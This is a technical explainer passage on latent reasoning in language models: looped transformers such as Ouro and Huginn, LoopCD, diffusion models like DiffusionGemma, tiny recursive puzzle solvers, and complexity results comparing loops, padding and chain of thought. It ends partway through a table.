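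Ouro can make a prediction after every loop, so it can also stop early. A small added layer, the exit gate, reads the hidden state after loop *t* and outputs a probability λₜ of stopping there. The probability of getting as far as loop *t* and then stopping is

*p*ₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁),

and the last loop gets whatever probability remains. If the first three gates output 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the four loops get probabilities of 0.10, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.16. The running totals are 0.10, 0.46, 0.84 and 1. The user sets a threshold, and the model stops at the first loop whose running total reaches it. A threshold of 0.4 would stop this token after two loops, and 0.5 would stop it after three.

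In pretraining, the gate and the rest of the model learn together. If ℓₜ is the loss on the next token after loop *t*, the loss at each position is

Σ *p*ₜℓₜ − β*H*(*p*),

where *H* is the entropy of the stopping probabilities and β sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the gate would drift towards always using the last loop. Later loops usually predict slightly better, so they would get more probability, which would give them more training and make them better still. The entropy term rewards the gate for spreading its probability over several loops.

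The researchers then froze the model and trained the gate alone to judge whether each loop was worth running. If *I*ₜ is the amount by which loop *t* lowers the loss, or zero if it doesn't, the target for the gate's probability of continuing is

*w*ₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−50(*I*ₜ − 0.005))).

A loop that lowers the loss by 0.1 gets a target of 0.99. A loop that brings no improvement still gets 0.44, the lowest possible target, because *I*ₜ can't be negative. The gate therefore learns only a slight preference for stopping after a useless loop.

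On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, this gate gave about 66 percent accuracy with an average of 2.5 loops. The gate from pretraining gave about 64 percent at the same average, and running all four loops gave 67.4 percent. A much simpler rule, which stops when the hidden state barely changes between loops, came within one or two points of the best gate. Huginn has no gate, but it can also stop early without extra training. When Geiping and colleagues stopped it once two successive loops made nearly identical predictions, its score on a conversation benchmark fell only from 5.63 to 5.56 out of 10.

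If a token stops looping early, the KV cache lacks its keys and values for the remaining loops, which later tokens may need. Huginn uses the deepest entry available instead. Looping also takes more memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a paper on looped models for code, notes that a standard cache stores separate keys and values for every loop. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro needs all four sets while it reads the prompt, but needs only the last loop's set while it writes. Keeping only that set lowered accuracy from 78.92 to 78.85 percent on GSM8K and from 82.4 to 80.4 percent on MATH-500. Keeping only the first loop's set lowered GSM8K accuracy to 18.7 percent.

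### How Ouro compares with larger models

The table compares the base models, before any fine-tuning for reasoning, with larger ordinary models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH-500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
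| HumanEval (coding) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that Ouro matches models two to three times its size. That is about right for memory, but Ouro uses more computation than an 8-billion-parameter model, because four loops through its 2.6 billion weights add up to 10.4 billion weight uses per token. Training data may also explain much of Ouro's large lead on MATH-500, since its last pretraining stage included many questions with worked solutions.

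After fine-tuning on written reasoning, the 2.6B model, now called Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, scored 64.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 50.3 on AIME 2025. Qwen3 8B scored 73.0 and 66.7. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, Ouro scored slightly higher than Qwen3, 76.4 to 75.3.

Running Ouro for more than the four loops it was trained with doesn't help. The first three rows below are for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, and the last is for the base model.

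| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 39.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 24.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 |

The drop is much steeper on competition maths than on MMLU, probably because the model writes thousands of tokens for each maths problem and small errors add up.

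Further training has had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without success, partly because fast text-generation software is built for every token to pass through the same number of layers. *Recurrent Self-Improvement* (2026) instead uses predictions from some loops to train other loops, on text the model generated itself. This brought Ouro-2.6B-Thinking to 71.7 percent on AIME 2024. Training with a rival method, RLTT, left the model at 56.7 percent, below its score before the extra training.

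### More knowledge, or better use of it?

Zhu and colleagues tested two explanations for Ouro's results. Loops might let the same weights store more facts, or they might help the model combine the facts it has.

To measure storage, the researchers generated biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 imaginary people, each with a random birth date, employer and other details. Because the details were random, they could calculate how many bits a model had to store in order to predict them. They trained small models with 1 to 40 million parameters and either one loop or four. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping added no storage capacity.

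Their test of combining knowledge used nested arithmetic problems where the answer is the remainder after dividing the total by 23. For example, (5 × 6) + 4 is 34, so the answer is 11. The models had to answer without writing any steps. The table shows accuracy in percent on the longest expressions each model trained on. All the looped models do 12 layers of computation, the same as the 12-layer model without loops.

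| Distinct layers | Loops | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |

Looping always beat using the same weights without loops. On the longest expressions, three layers run four times beat 12 separate layers by 57 points. But the task suits looping unusually well because it repeats the same few operations. A looped model has to learn them only once, while an ordinary model may have to learn them separately in different layers.

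Looped models also needed fewer training examples to answer questions that chain three facts, such as who teaches the instructor of someone's mentor. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studied two-fact questions that Ouro gets wrong after the first loop and right after the third. The researchers took the third loop's attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier positions the model draws on, and put them into the first loop to see whether this corrected the answer. They conclude that later loops redirect the search for the second fact.

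*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared loops with extra layers by running a four-layer model up to 12 times. Accuracy followed α log *D* + β, where *D* is the total depth, for both loops and new layers. On simple reasoning tasks, α was 1.19 times as large for loops, so each doubling of depth raised accuracy slightly more when the model reused its layers, even though it had fewer weights.

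### Adding loops to an existing model

Developers can convert an existing model into a looped one instead of training from scratch. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted three models with about a billion parameters each. For example, they split TinyLlama's 22 layers by keeping the first four as the prelude, dropping the next six, and using the following eight as the core and the last four as the coda. They then added a matrix that combines the core's output with the prelude's, as in Huginn.

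Looping sends the output of the core's last layer back into its first layer, which previously received only the output of the layer before it. This can work because each transformer layer adds an update to a running vector, so all the layers use roughly the same representation. The model still has to adjust to the new input, and McLeish and colleagues gradually raised the average number of loops during training. This gave a lower loss for the same amount of computation than using the full number from the start.

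Removing six layers also damages the model's general language ability. To restore it, the researchers added a "healing" phase of 26 billion tokens of web text before the main training on text, instructions and maths. The looped model in the table ran 32 loops.

| Model | Healing | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TinyLlama | No | 61.2 | 35.2 | 45.1 | 46.2 | 14.4 |
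| Looped TinyLlama | No | 52.7 | 32.7 | 39.4 | 52.0 | 14.5 |
| Ordinary TinyLlama | Yes | 62.5 | 36.5 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 12.8 |
| Looped TinyLlama | Yes | 65.2 | 37.7 | 44.8 | 51.2 | 14.2 |

The looped model gained five to six points on GSM8K with 73 percent of the original's non-embedding weights, but barely improved on the harder MATH problems. At 32 loops, it runs 264 layer steps per token, compared with the original's 22. In a separate experiment that used only maths data, looped models did better than the models they were made from for the same training computation.

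Reusing weights saves a lot of training. McLeish and colleagues trained one looped model from Llama's weights and another from random ones, each on 120 billion tokens, and estimated that the second would need at least 950 billion tokens to match the first. They haven't tested the conversion on larger models. Liu and colleagues describe Looped-Qwen3, which skips the training. It repeats some of the middle layers of Qwen3-4B and applies only part of each update, so that the state doesn't stray too far.

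### Using the first loop to correct the last

Looped models normally discard the predictions from their early loops. Liu and colleagues, at Apple, developed a method called LoopCD that uses them to improve the final prediction without further training. If *z*₁ holds the token scores after the first loop and *z*ᵣ the scores after the last, the new scores are

*z*′ = *z*ᵣ + ω(*z*ᵣ − *z*₁),

where ω sets the strength. Suppose that in the lamp problem "22" rises from 2.0 to 3.0 between the first and last loops, and "23" rises from 2.5 to 3.1. The model would favour "23". With ω at 0.3, "22" gets 3.30 and "23" gets 3.28, so the token that was rising faster wins.

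In the adaptive version, the strength depends on the gap between the two highest probabilities:

ω = ωₘₐₓ × (1 − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)).

The method changes almost nothing when the model is nearly certain. Another version applies the same formula to hidden states before the coda, which avoids running the coda twice.

The table shows accuracy in percent with the adaptive version, for some of the largest gains and some of the scores that fell.

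| Model and benchmark | Without LoopCD | With LoopCD |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 61.88 | 73.33 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 49.58 | 56.88 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 64.05 | 67.29 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 50.83 | 59.17 |
| Huginn, HumanEval | 23.17 | 28.66 |
| Huginn, MBPP (short coding tasks) | 42.06 | 41.27 |
| Ouro-1.4B, WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.80 | 68.35 |
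| Ouro-2.6B, WinoGrande | 77.66 | 75.93 |
| Parcae-1.3B, PhysicalIQA | 72.03 | 70.35 |
| Looped-Qwen3, ARC-Easy | 79.25 | 78.58 |

Parcae is another family of small models trained with loops from the start. LoopCD raised their average score across seven multiple-choice benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.6 points, depending on the model. On ARC-Challenge, it added 6 to 13 points on the 20% of questions where the models were least confident, and at most 0.4 points on the 20% where they were most confident.

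The 11.45-point gain on AIME 2024 means the model solved between three and four more of the test's 30 problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each. Part of the gain may come from offsetting harm from the fourth loop, since Zhu and colleagues scored 70.3 percent with the same model just by stopping after the third. That can't explain the gain on AIME 2025, where stopping early made no difference.

LoopCD can also save computation. With LoopCD and half their usual loops, Huginn, Parcae and Looped-Qwen3 did at least as well on the multiple-choice benchmarks as they did with all their loops and no LoopCD, using 22.5 to 48.2 percent less computation. But halving the loops without LoopCD lowered scores by at most 1.3 points, so the other half added little on these questions.

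An earlier paper, also called *LoopCD* (2026), contrasts loops in much the same way. It tunes the choice of early loop, trying the sixth, eighth and tenth for Huginn because very early loops can be noisy.

### Looped models that anyone can download

The largest recent release is Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines published on November 20, 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. The table compares it with other open looped models.

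| Model | Parameters | Layers that repeat | Loops | Layer steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5B | 4 of 8 | 32 (typical) | 132 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 1.4B | All 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6B | All 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3B | All 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4B (3.4B active) | 12 of 24 | 3 | 48 |

Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) says the loop makes Inkling 2 Mini work as if it had more parameters, which is true of its computation but not of its stored knowledge. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that more passes improved a research version of the model on tests with long contexts, but not on tests of factual knowledge. This agrees with the result from Ouro's imaginary biographies, though the Inkling model is much more capable.

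The research version can run a variable number of loops. On a serial reasoning benchmark, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had used in training, whereas Ouro got worse beyond its training depth. Training with a varying number of loops, which Huginn also used, may explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two approaches on otherwise identical models.

Thinking Machines also says that looping lets Inkling 2 Mini reach answers in fewer tokens, and the research version did write shorter chains of thought when it ran more loops. But Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the model wrote about 38 percent more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B, an open model without a mixture of experts, while matching it on a broad index of benchmarks. Inkling 2 Mini still needed only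 about a third of the computation, because it uses 5.4 billion weights per token, even counting reused weights once for each loop. Much of that reduction comes from the mixture of experts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the loops contribute.

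## Can a model reason by revising a whole draft answer?

A model can also reason by drafting a whole answer and revising all of it repeatedly until it stops changing. This suits problems where every part of the answer constrains the others. Networks with only 7 million parameters now solve nearly all of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles this way. General language models have gained less from it. DiffusionGemma, which revises blocks of text, is up to four times as fast as the Gemma model it is built on, but it scores much lower on competition maths.

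### An early digit that has to change

In this small Sudoku, every row, column and 2 × 2 corner block must contain the digits 1 to 4 once.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ? | ? | 3 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 4 | ? | 1 | 3 |
| Row 4 | ? | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the top-left cell of a sudoku could be 1 or 2, going by the digits already in its row, column and block. A model that writes from left to right puts 1 there and 2 next to it. Row 3 then needs a 2 and row 4 needs a 1, and both clash with the top row. The model can't go back, so it has to break a rule or write a second grid. To avoid this, it would have had to work out the lower rows in its layers before writing anything.

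A model that revises can start with the same mistake. Its first draft has 1 and 2 at the top, 2 in row 3 and 1 in row 4. On the next pass, every cell can use information from every other cell. The digits in rows 3 and 4 are the only ones those rows allow, so the model swaps the two at the top. Another pass changes nothing, so the model stops.

### Scoring a draft and improving the score

Energy-based models learn a function *E*(*x*, *y*), called the energy, which is low when the answer *y* fits the question *x* and high when it doesn't. The model starts from a random *y* and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

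*y*ᵢ₊₁ = *y*ᵢ − α∇*E*(*x*, *y*ᵢ),

where ∇*E* is the gradient with respect to the answer and α is the step size. Suppose *y* is the number of lamps in the lamp problem, the energy is (*y* − 22)² and α is 0.25. From a first guess of 10, the gradient is −24, so the next guess is 16. After that come 19 and 20.5, while the energy falls from 144 to 36, 9 and 2.25.

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer to compute the energy. Its language models still write from left to right, so the draft they refine is a set of probabilities for the next token. A model can also use the energy to check its predictions, by refining several random starting guesses and keeping the one with the lowest energy.

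Training this way takes much more computation than training an ordinary transformer. The model takes two or three refinement steps, and the loss compares the result with the true next token. Each step already contains a gradient, so backpropagating through it requires gradients of gradients. For a model with *N* parameters, ordinary training takes about 6*N* operations per token. An energy step takes about 10*N* per position and needs twice as many positions, for a total of about 20*N*, or 3.33 times as much. With two steps, pretraining took 6.66 times the computation of an ordinary transformer. Training became unstable with more than three steps.

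As the researchers added training data, the energy-based models improved at a rate up to 35 percent higher than ordinary transformers did. But the advantage was slight when they compared models by parameters or total computation, and the largest model had only about 800 million parameters. Extra refinement and self-checking improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as much as 29 percent. The ordinary transformer didn't improve, but it had no way to use more passes on a token.

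These models were too small to benefit from a chain of thought, so the experiments don't show how refinement compares with written reasoning. Gladstone and colleagues measured the models' perplexity on GSM8K, but not how many problems they could solve. The energy-based model scored 43.3 and the ordinary one 49.6 (lower is better). Early in training, picking the lowest-energy guess from ten was sometimes worse than picking it from two, probably because some bad guesses had low energies. More training reduced this problem.

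### Filling in the blanks in any order

Text diffusion models revise drafts without computing an energy. In the most common version, training replaces a random share of the tokens with masks, and the model learns to predict the missing tokens from the rest. To answer a question, it starts with an answer that is all masks and predicts every token at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, masks the others again and repeats. In the small Sudoku, it could fill in the lower rows first, since each of those cells has only one possible digit.

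This approach produced large gains on planning puzzles. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained small models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With four numbers, a diffusion model solved 91.5 percent of the problems, while a left-to-right model of the same size solved 45.8 percent. With five numbers, the scores were 46.6 and 5.1 percent. On ordinary Sudoku, a diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved every test puzzle, while a left-to-right model solved 20.7 percent.

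The left-to-right model's errors show why order matters. Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and a target of 87, it wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, and finally 11 + 64 = 87. The first two equations are correct, but their results can't be combined to make 87, so the model ended with a false equation that gave the target. Ye and colleagues call this "the regretful compromise". Of the model's first equations, 0.2 percent were arithmetically wrong, compared with 48.9 percent of its last ones.

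Repeated passes explain only part of the diffusion model's lead. When it filled in the whole solution in a single pass, it still solved 75 percent of the four-number problems, so much of the benefit must come from learning to predict tokens in any order. On five-number problems, a single pass solved only 12.7 percent, and the extra passes mattered far more. The left-to-right models also had to write the solution directly, without trying combinations first. A left-to-right model that had learned to write out its search solved 54.2 percent of the four-number problems.

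### How DiffusionGemma revises text

The two main weaknesses of early text diffusion models, according to *Planner and Executor* (2025), were that they produced text of a fixed length and predicted text less well than left-to-right models. DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, removes the fixed-length limit by revising one block at a time. It has the architecture of Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token.

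Google and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* describe the process as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt once and stores its keys and values.
2. It fills a "canvas" of 256 positions with random tokens instead of masks.
3. It runs a forward pass in which every position on the canvas can attend to every other, and predicts a token for each.
4. The sampler keeps the more certain predictions and puts new random tokens in the other positions.
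5. The next pass receives this canvas along with a soft token for each position.
6. When the predictions are confident and stop changing, the model adds the block to its cache and starts a new canvas.

The sampler selects which tokens to keep using entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Cold Stop also uses. It ranks the positions from most to least certain and keeps the largest group whose entropies, leaving out the highest, add up to no more than 0.1. If four positions have entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60, it keeps the first three, because 0.02 + 0.05 is 0.07. Adding the fourth would raise the sum to 0.37. The sampler repeats this selection on every pass, so a token it kept earlier can still change.

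The model sometimes corrects itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. After four passes, its draft began with 9. Over the next three, it filled in the reasoning after the answer and changed the answer to 8, which is right if 400 doesn't count. In other cases, the model settled on an answer too early and never changed it, even when its reasoning supported a different one.

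Drafts can also contain intermediate steps that disappear from the final text. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any number ending in 3. It often wrote the number first, used it to compute later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold".

DiffusionGemma still scores well below the ordinary model. The first two rows of the table come from NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*, and the last comes from AI Beat (2026).

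| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic knowledge) | 77.6% | 82.6% |
| AIME 2026 | 69.1% | 88.3% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1429 | 1718 |

The gap is widest on tasks where long reasoning matters most. One reason may be that DiffusionGemma writes shorter chains of thought, as it did on every test where the DeepMind paper compared lengths. Its main advantage is speed. An ordinary model loads its weights from memory for every token, while DiffusionGemma works on 256 positions per load. Google reports more than 1,000 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100.

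DiffusionGemma can revise its draft answers, but Google found that it solved about 0 percent of Sudoku puzzles as released. After fine-tuning on Sudoku, it solved 80 percent and needed fewer passes.

### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

Other researchers train very small networks from scratch on a single kind of puzzle. Guan Wang and colleagues started this line of work with *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). Their model, HRM, has 27 million parameters in two modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. The paper also introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a set of exceptionally hard puzzles. After training on only 1,000 examples, HRM solved 55 percent of the test puzzles.

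HRM attracted even more attention by scoring about 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured grids. Each task shows a few pairs of grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, investigated the result in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On hidden tasks, HRM scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

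The two-speed design mattered little. When ARC Prize replaced it with a plain transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about five points of the original. The outer loop, which feeds each draft back in for another round, mattered much more. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.

The outer loop helped mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but run for only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one round. So at least on ARC-AGI, learning to improve drafts also made the first draft much better, and further rounds at test time added less. On Sudoku, though, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that HRM and other recurrent models steadily reduced the number of wrong cells over 16 steps at test time, while models without recurrence stayed at more than 30 wrong out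 of 81.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network, *f*, with two layers and about 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer *a* and a scratch state *z*. If *x* is the embedded puzzle, the updates, as *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives them, are

*z* ← *f*(*z*, *a* + *x*), repeated several times, and then

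*a* ← *f*(*a*, *z*).

Training scores the draft after each round of these updates, so the error signal doesn't have to travel back through the whole process. Coconut's answer-only training, which failed, had no intermediate signal.

### When more passes undo a solved puzzle

TRM passes only its latest state to the next update, so a bad update can erase good work. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) call this latent overthinking in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. In their test on Sudoku-Extreme, TRM's accuracy peaked at 62.2 percent after 468 layers of computation and fell to 58.1 percent after 1,872. TRM also failed on 19.7 percent of the puzzles that both it and their own model had solved early on, 36 updates before.

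Their model, InfiLoop, also has 7 million parameters but keeps a running average of its past states. If *h*ₜ₋₁ is the average so far and *z*ₜ is the network's newest proposal, the next state is

*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + γₜ(*z*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁), with γₜ = *e*ₜ / (β*D*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ).

Here *e*ₜ is a learned weight for the proposal, *D*ₜ₋₁ is the total weight of the earlier ones, and β, which is below 1, makes old proposals count for less. If β*D*ₜ₋₁ is 4, the state moves a fifth of the way towards a proposal with weight 1 and nine tenths of the way towards one with weight 36.

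The weights track whether the board is right, although they aren't trained on labels marking proposals as good or bad. γ averaged about 0.40 while InfiLoop was still searching and jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the puzzle. InfiLoop kept every solution that TRM's test covered and reached 90.9 percent after 1,872 layers. A version that weighted all proposals equally reached 84.1 percent, so plain averaging accounts for most of the improvement over TRM, and the learned weights add about seven points.

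The table shows each model's reported score in percent. The ARC-AGI scores allow two attempts. FPRM, another small solver, stops when its state settles at a fixed point (*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, 2026).

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27M | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 7M | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
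| FPRM | 7M | 94.2 | 87.0 | 47.5 | 6.2 |
| InfiLoop | 7M | 97.9 | 87.4 | 49.1 | 13.6 |

InfiLoop has the best score in every column, but its lead on mazes is tiny. Li and colleagues also list URM, a competing model with 14 million parameters, as scoring at least 16.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with a single attempt.

InfiLoop does keep improving for more than 20,000 layers, as claimed, but only slightly. In the depth study, accuracy rose from 92.4 percent at 3,744 layers to 92.7 percent at 24,960, with nearly seven times the computation. It never reached the headline 97.9 percent in that study. TRMs also vary in how much they overthink. A separately trained copy scored 73.6 percent in the main comparison and 83.7 percent at 24,960 layers.

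### Why puzzle results may not carry over

Li and colleagues compare InfiLoop with DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, which all scored 0 percent on Sudoku-Extreme. Those models date from early 2025 and had not trained specifically for the task. InfiLoop trained on about a million variations of 1,000 puzzles and can only solve Sudoku. An ordinary search program can also solve Sudoku, without any learning. Newer language models are well ahead on ARC-AGI. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 75.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 31.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

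The small solvers' ARC-AGI scores also depend on training for the test tasks themselves. HRM trains on the example pairs of each test task, though not on the answers it has to give. Its input includes an ID for the task rather than the examples, and it learns which rule goes with each ID, so it can't attempt a task whose ID wasn't in its training data. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only the test tasks' example pairs, it still scored 31 percent, compared with 41 percent for the full version. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that much of TRM's score comes from running it on many altered copies of each task and taking a majority vote.

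Sudoku is also unusually well suited to revision because the answer has a fixed size, only one solution is correct, and training can mark every cell right or wrong. An essay or a proof has none of these properties. Computation is another obstacle, because InfiLoop recomputes the keys and values for the whole board at every update. That is little work for 81 cells but a lot for a document of 100,000 tokens. DiffusionGemma avoids most of this work by freezing each finished block, but then it can't correct an error in an earlier block.

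The overthinking problem, at least, seems to carry over. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) traced the hidden states of looped transformers on a maths problem, a science question and a factual question. The states changed a lot in the first loop, then kept drifting in later loops instead of settling. These are only three examples, but they fit with Ouro's falling scores beyond four loops. The paper's remedy is to limit the size of each update and correct its direction. Li and colleagues say InfiLoop's averaging would also work in an ordinary looped transformer, but they tested it only on puzzles.

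## What can latent reasoning compute in principle?

Complexity theorists study which problems a model could solve with the best possible weights, whether or not training would find them. They have proved that filler tokens let a transformer do more work in parallel, that loops add depth, and that a long enough chain of thought lets it solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve efficiently. When the work splits into parallel parts, loops need far fewer sequential steps than writing the steps out. Written tokens have advantages in storage, randomness and error correction.

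### Measuring parallel work with circuits

Theorists usually compare transformers with Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that turn input bits into a yes or a no. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that circuits are a good match because a transformer also works through a fixed number of parallel stages.

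The classes below describe how a circuit may grow with the input length *n*. "Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³.

- AC⁰ has fixed depth and polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates. It can't tell whether a long string has an odd number of ones.
- TC⁰ adds gates that count, such as one that checks whether most of its inputs are on.
- TC¹, TC² and so on allow the depth to grow like log *n*, (log *n*)² and so on.
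- NC is the union of these classes, and covers problems that many processors can solve quickly together.
- P covers everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, even if every step depends on the one before.

The next table gives the main results for transformers with a fixed set of layers.

| Extra computation | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| Polynomial padding | Exactly TC⁰ |
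| (log *n*)ᵈ loops and polynomial padding | Exactly TCᵈ |
| About log *n* written steps | At most TC⁰ |
| Polynomially many written steps | Exactly P |

These results assume that each number in the model has a small multiple of log *n* bits. This is fairly realistic, because log₂ *n* is about 20 when *n* is a million.

A transformer without extra computation stays within TC⁰ because counting gates can carry out each layer's sums and comparisons in a few rounds, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. If the standard conjectures about complexity classes are right, such a model can't track a changing state through arbitrarily long inputs, or always tell whether two points in a graph are connected.

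Real inputs have a limited length, though. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate that 32 layers are enough to track a state over 107 symbols or check connections among 128 points. With 80 layers, those numbers rise to about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. So the TC⁰ limit is probably not why a large model fails on a short problem.

### How written steps reach every problem in P

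A written step can store the result of one gate in a circuit, and later steps can look it up. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses this to show that a transformer with *T* written steps can evaluate any circuit with *T* gates. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that transformers with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

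Allowing more steps always lets transformers solve more problems, at least once the number of steps grows as fast as the input length, *n*. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers can solve some problems in about *n*^1.01 steps that no transformer can solve in about *n* steps. The same holds for any exponent above 1.

### What padding and loops add

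Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that polynomial padding lets a transformer solve every problem in TC⁰. If a problem requires checking every combination of *k* positions in an input of *n* tokens, the model can use *n*ᵏ padding tokens, one for each combination, and check them all in parallel. For three positions in a 100-token input, that takes a million padding tokens, so polynomial padding can be far more than anyone would use.

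London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, instead give each gate and wire of a circuit its own pause token. Two transformer layers then simulate one circuit layer. The first copies earlier results to the wires, and the second combines them at the gates. Each embedding needs only about log *n* numbers. If the precision of each number doesn't increase with input length, padding lets transformers compute only the functions in AC⁰.

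*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with polynomial padding, what a transformer can compute depends mainly on its precision and depth. Wider vectors add no power once each position has enough bits to record where it is in the input, and ordinary softmax attention is as powerful as the simplified attention used in earlier proofs.

Loops add depth instead, and even a few of them help. In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and makes 64 swaps. Written reasoning can follow the ball one swap at a time. A looped model can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs to leave 32 moves, then combine those in pairs to leave 16, and so on. Only one move remains after six rounds, because 2⁶ is 64. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* proves that a single layer looped about log₂ *n* times can combine *n* operations of this kind. Merrill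 and Sabharwal show that, if the standard conjectures hold, the number of written steps must grow faster than log *n* for the hardest state-tracking problems.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) generalises this. Written reasoning can solve a problem in a number of steps proportional to the size of the computation, but loops or continuous thoughts need a number proportional to its depth. The original lamp problem has two products, a sum and a doubling, so its size is four and its depth is three. With 1,024 kinds of box, there would be 1,024 products, 1,023 sums of two numbers and one doubling. Written reasoning would then take 2,048 steps, while latent reasoning would take only 12 rounds if the model adds the numbers in pairs.

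They also trained small models on four tasks of this kind. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Computation | Combining 64 operations | Graph connectivity | Arithmetic | Edit distance between strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
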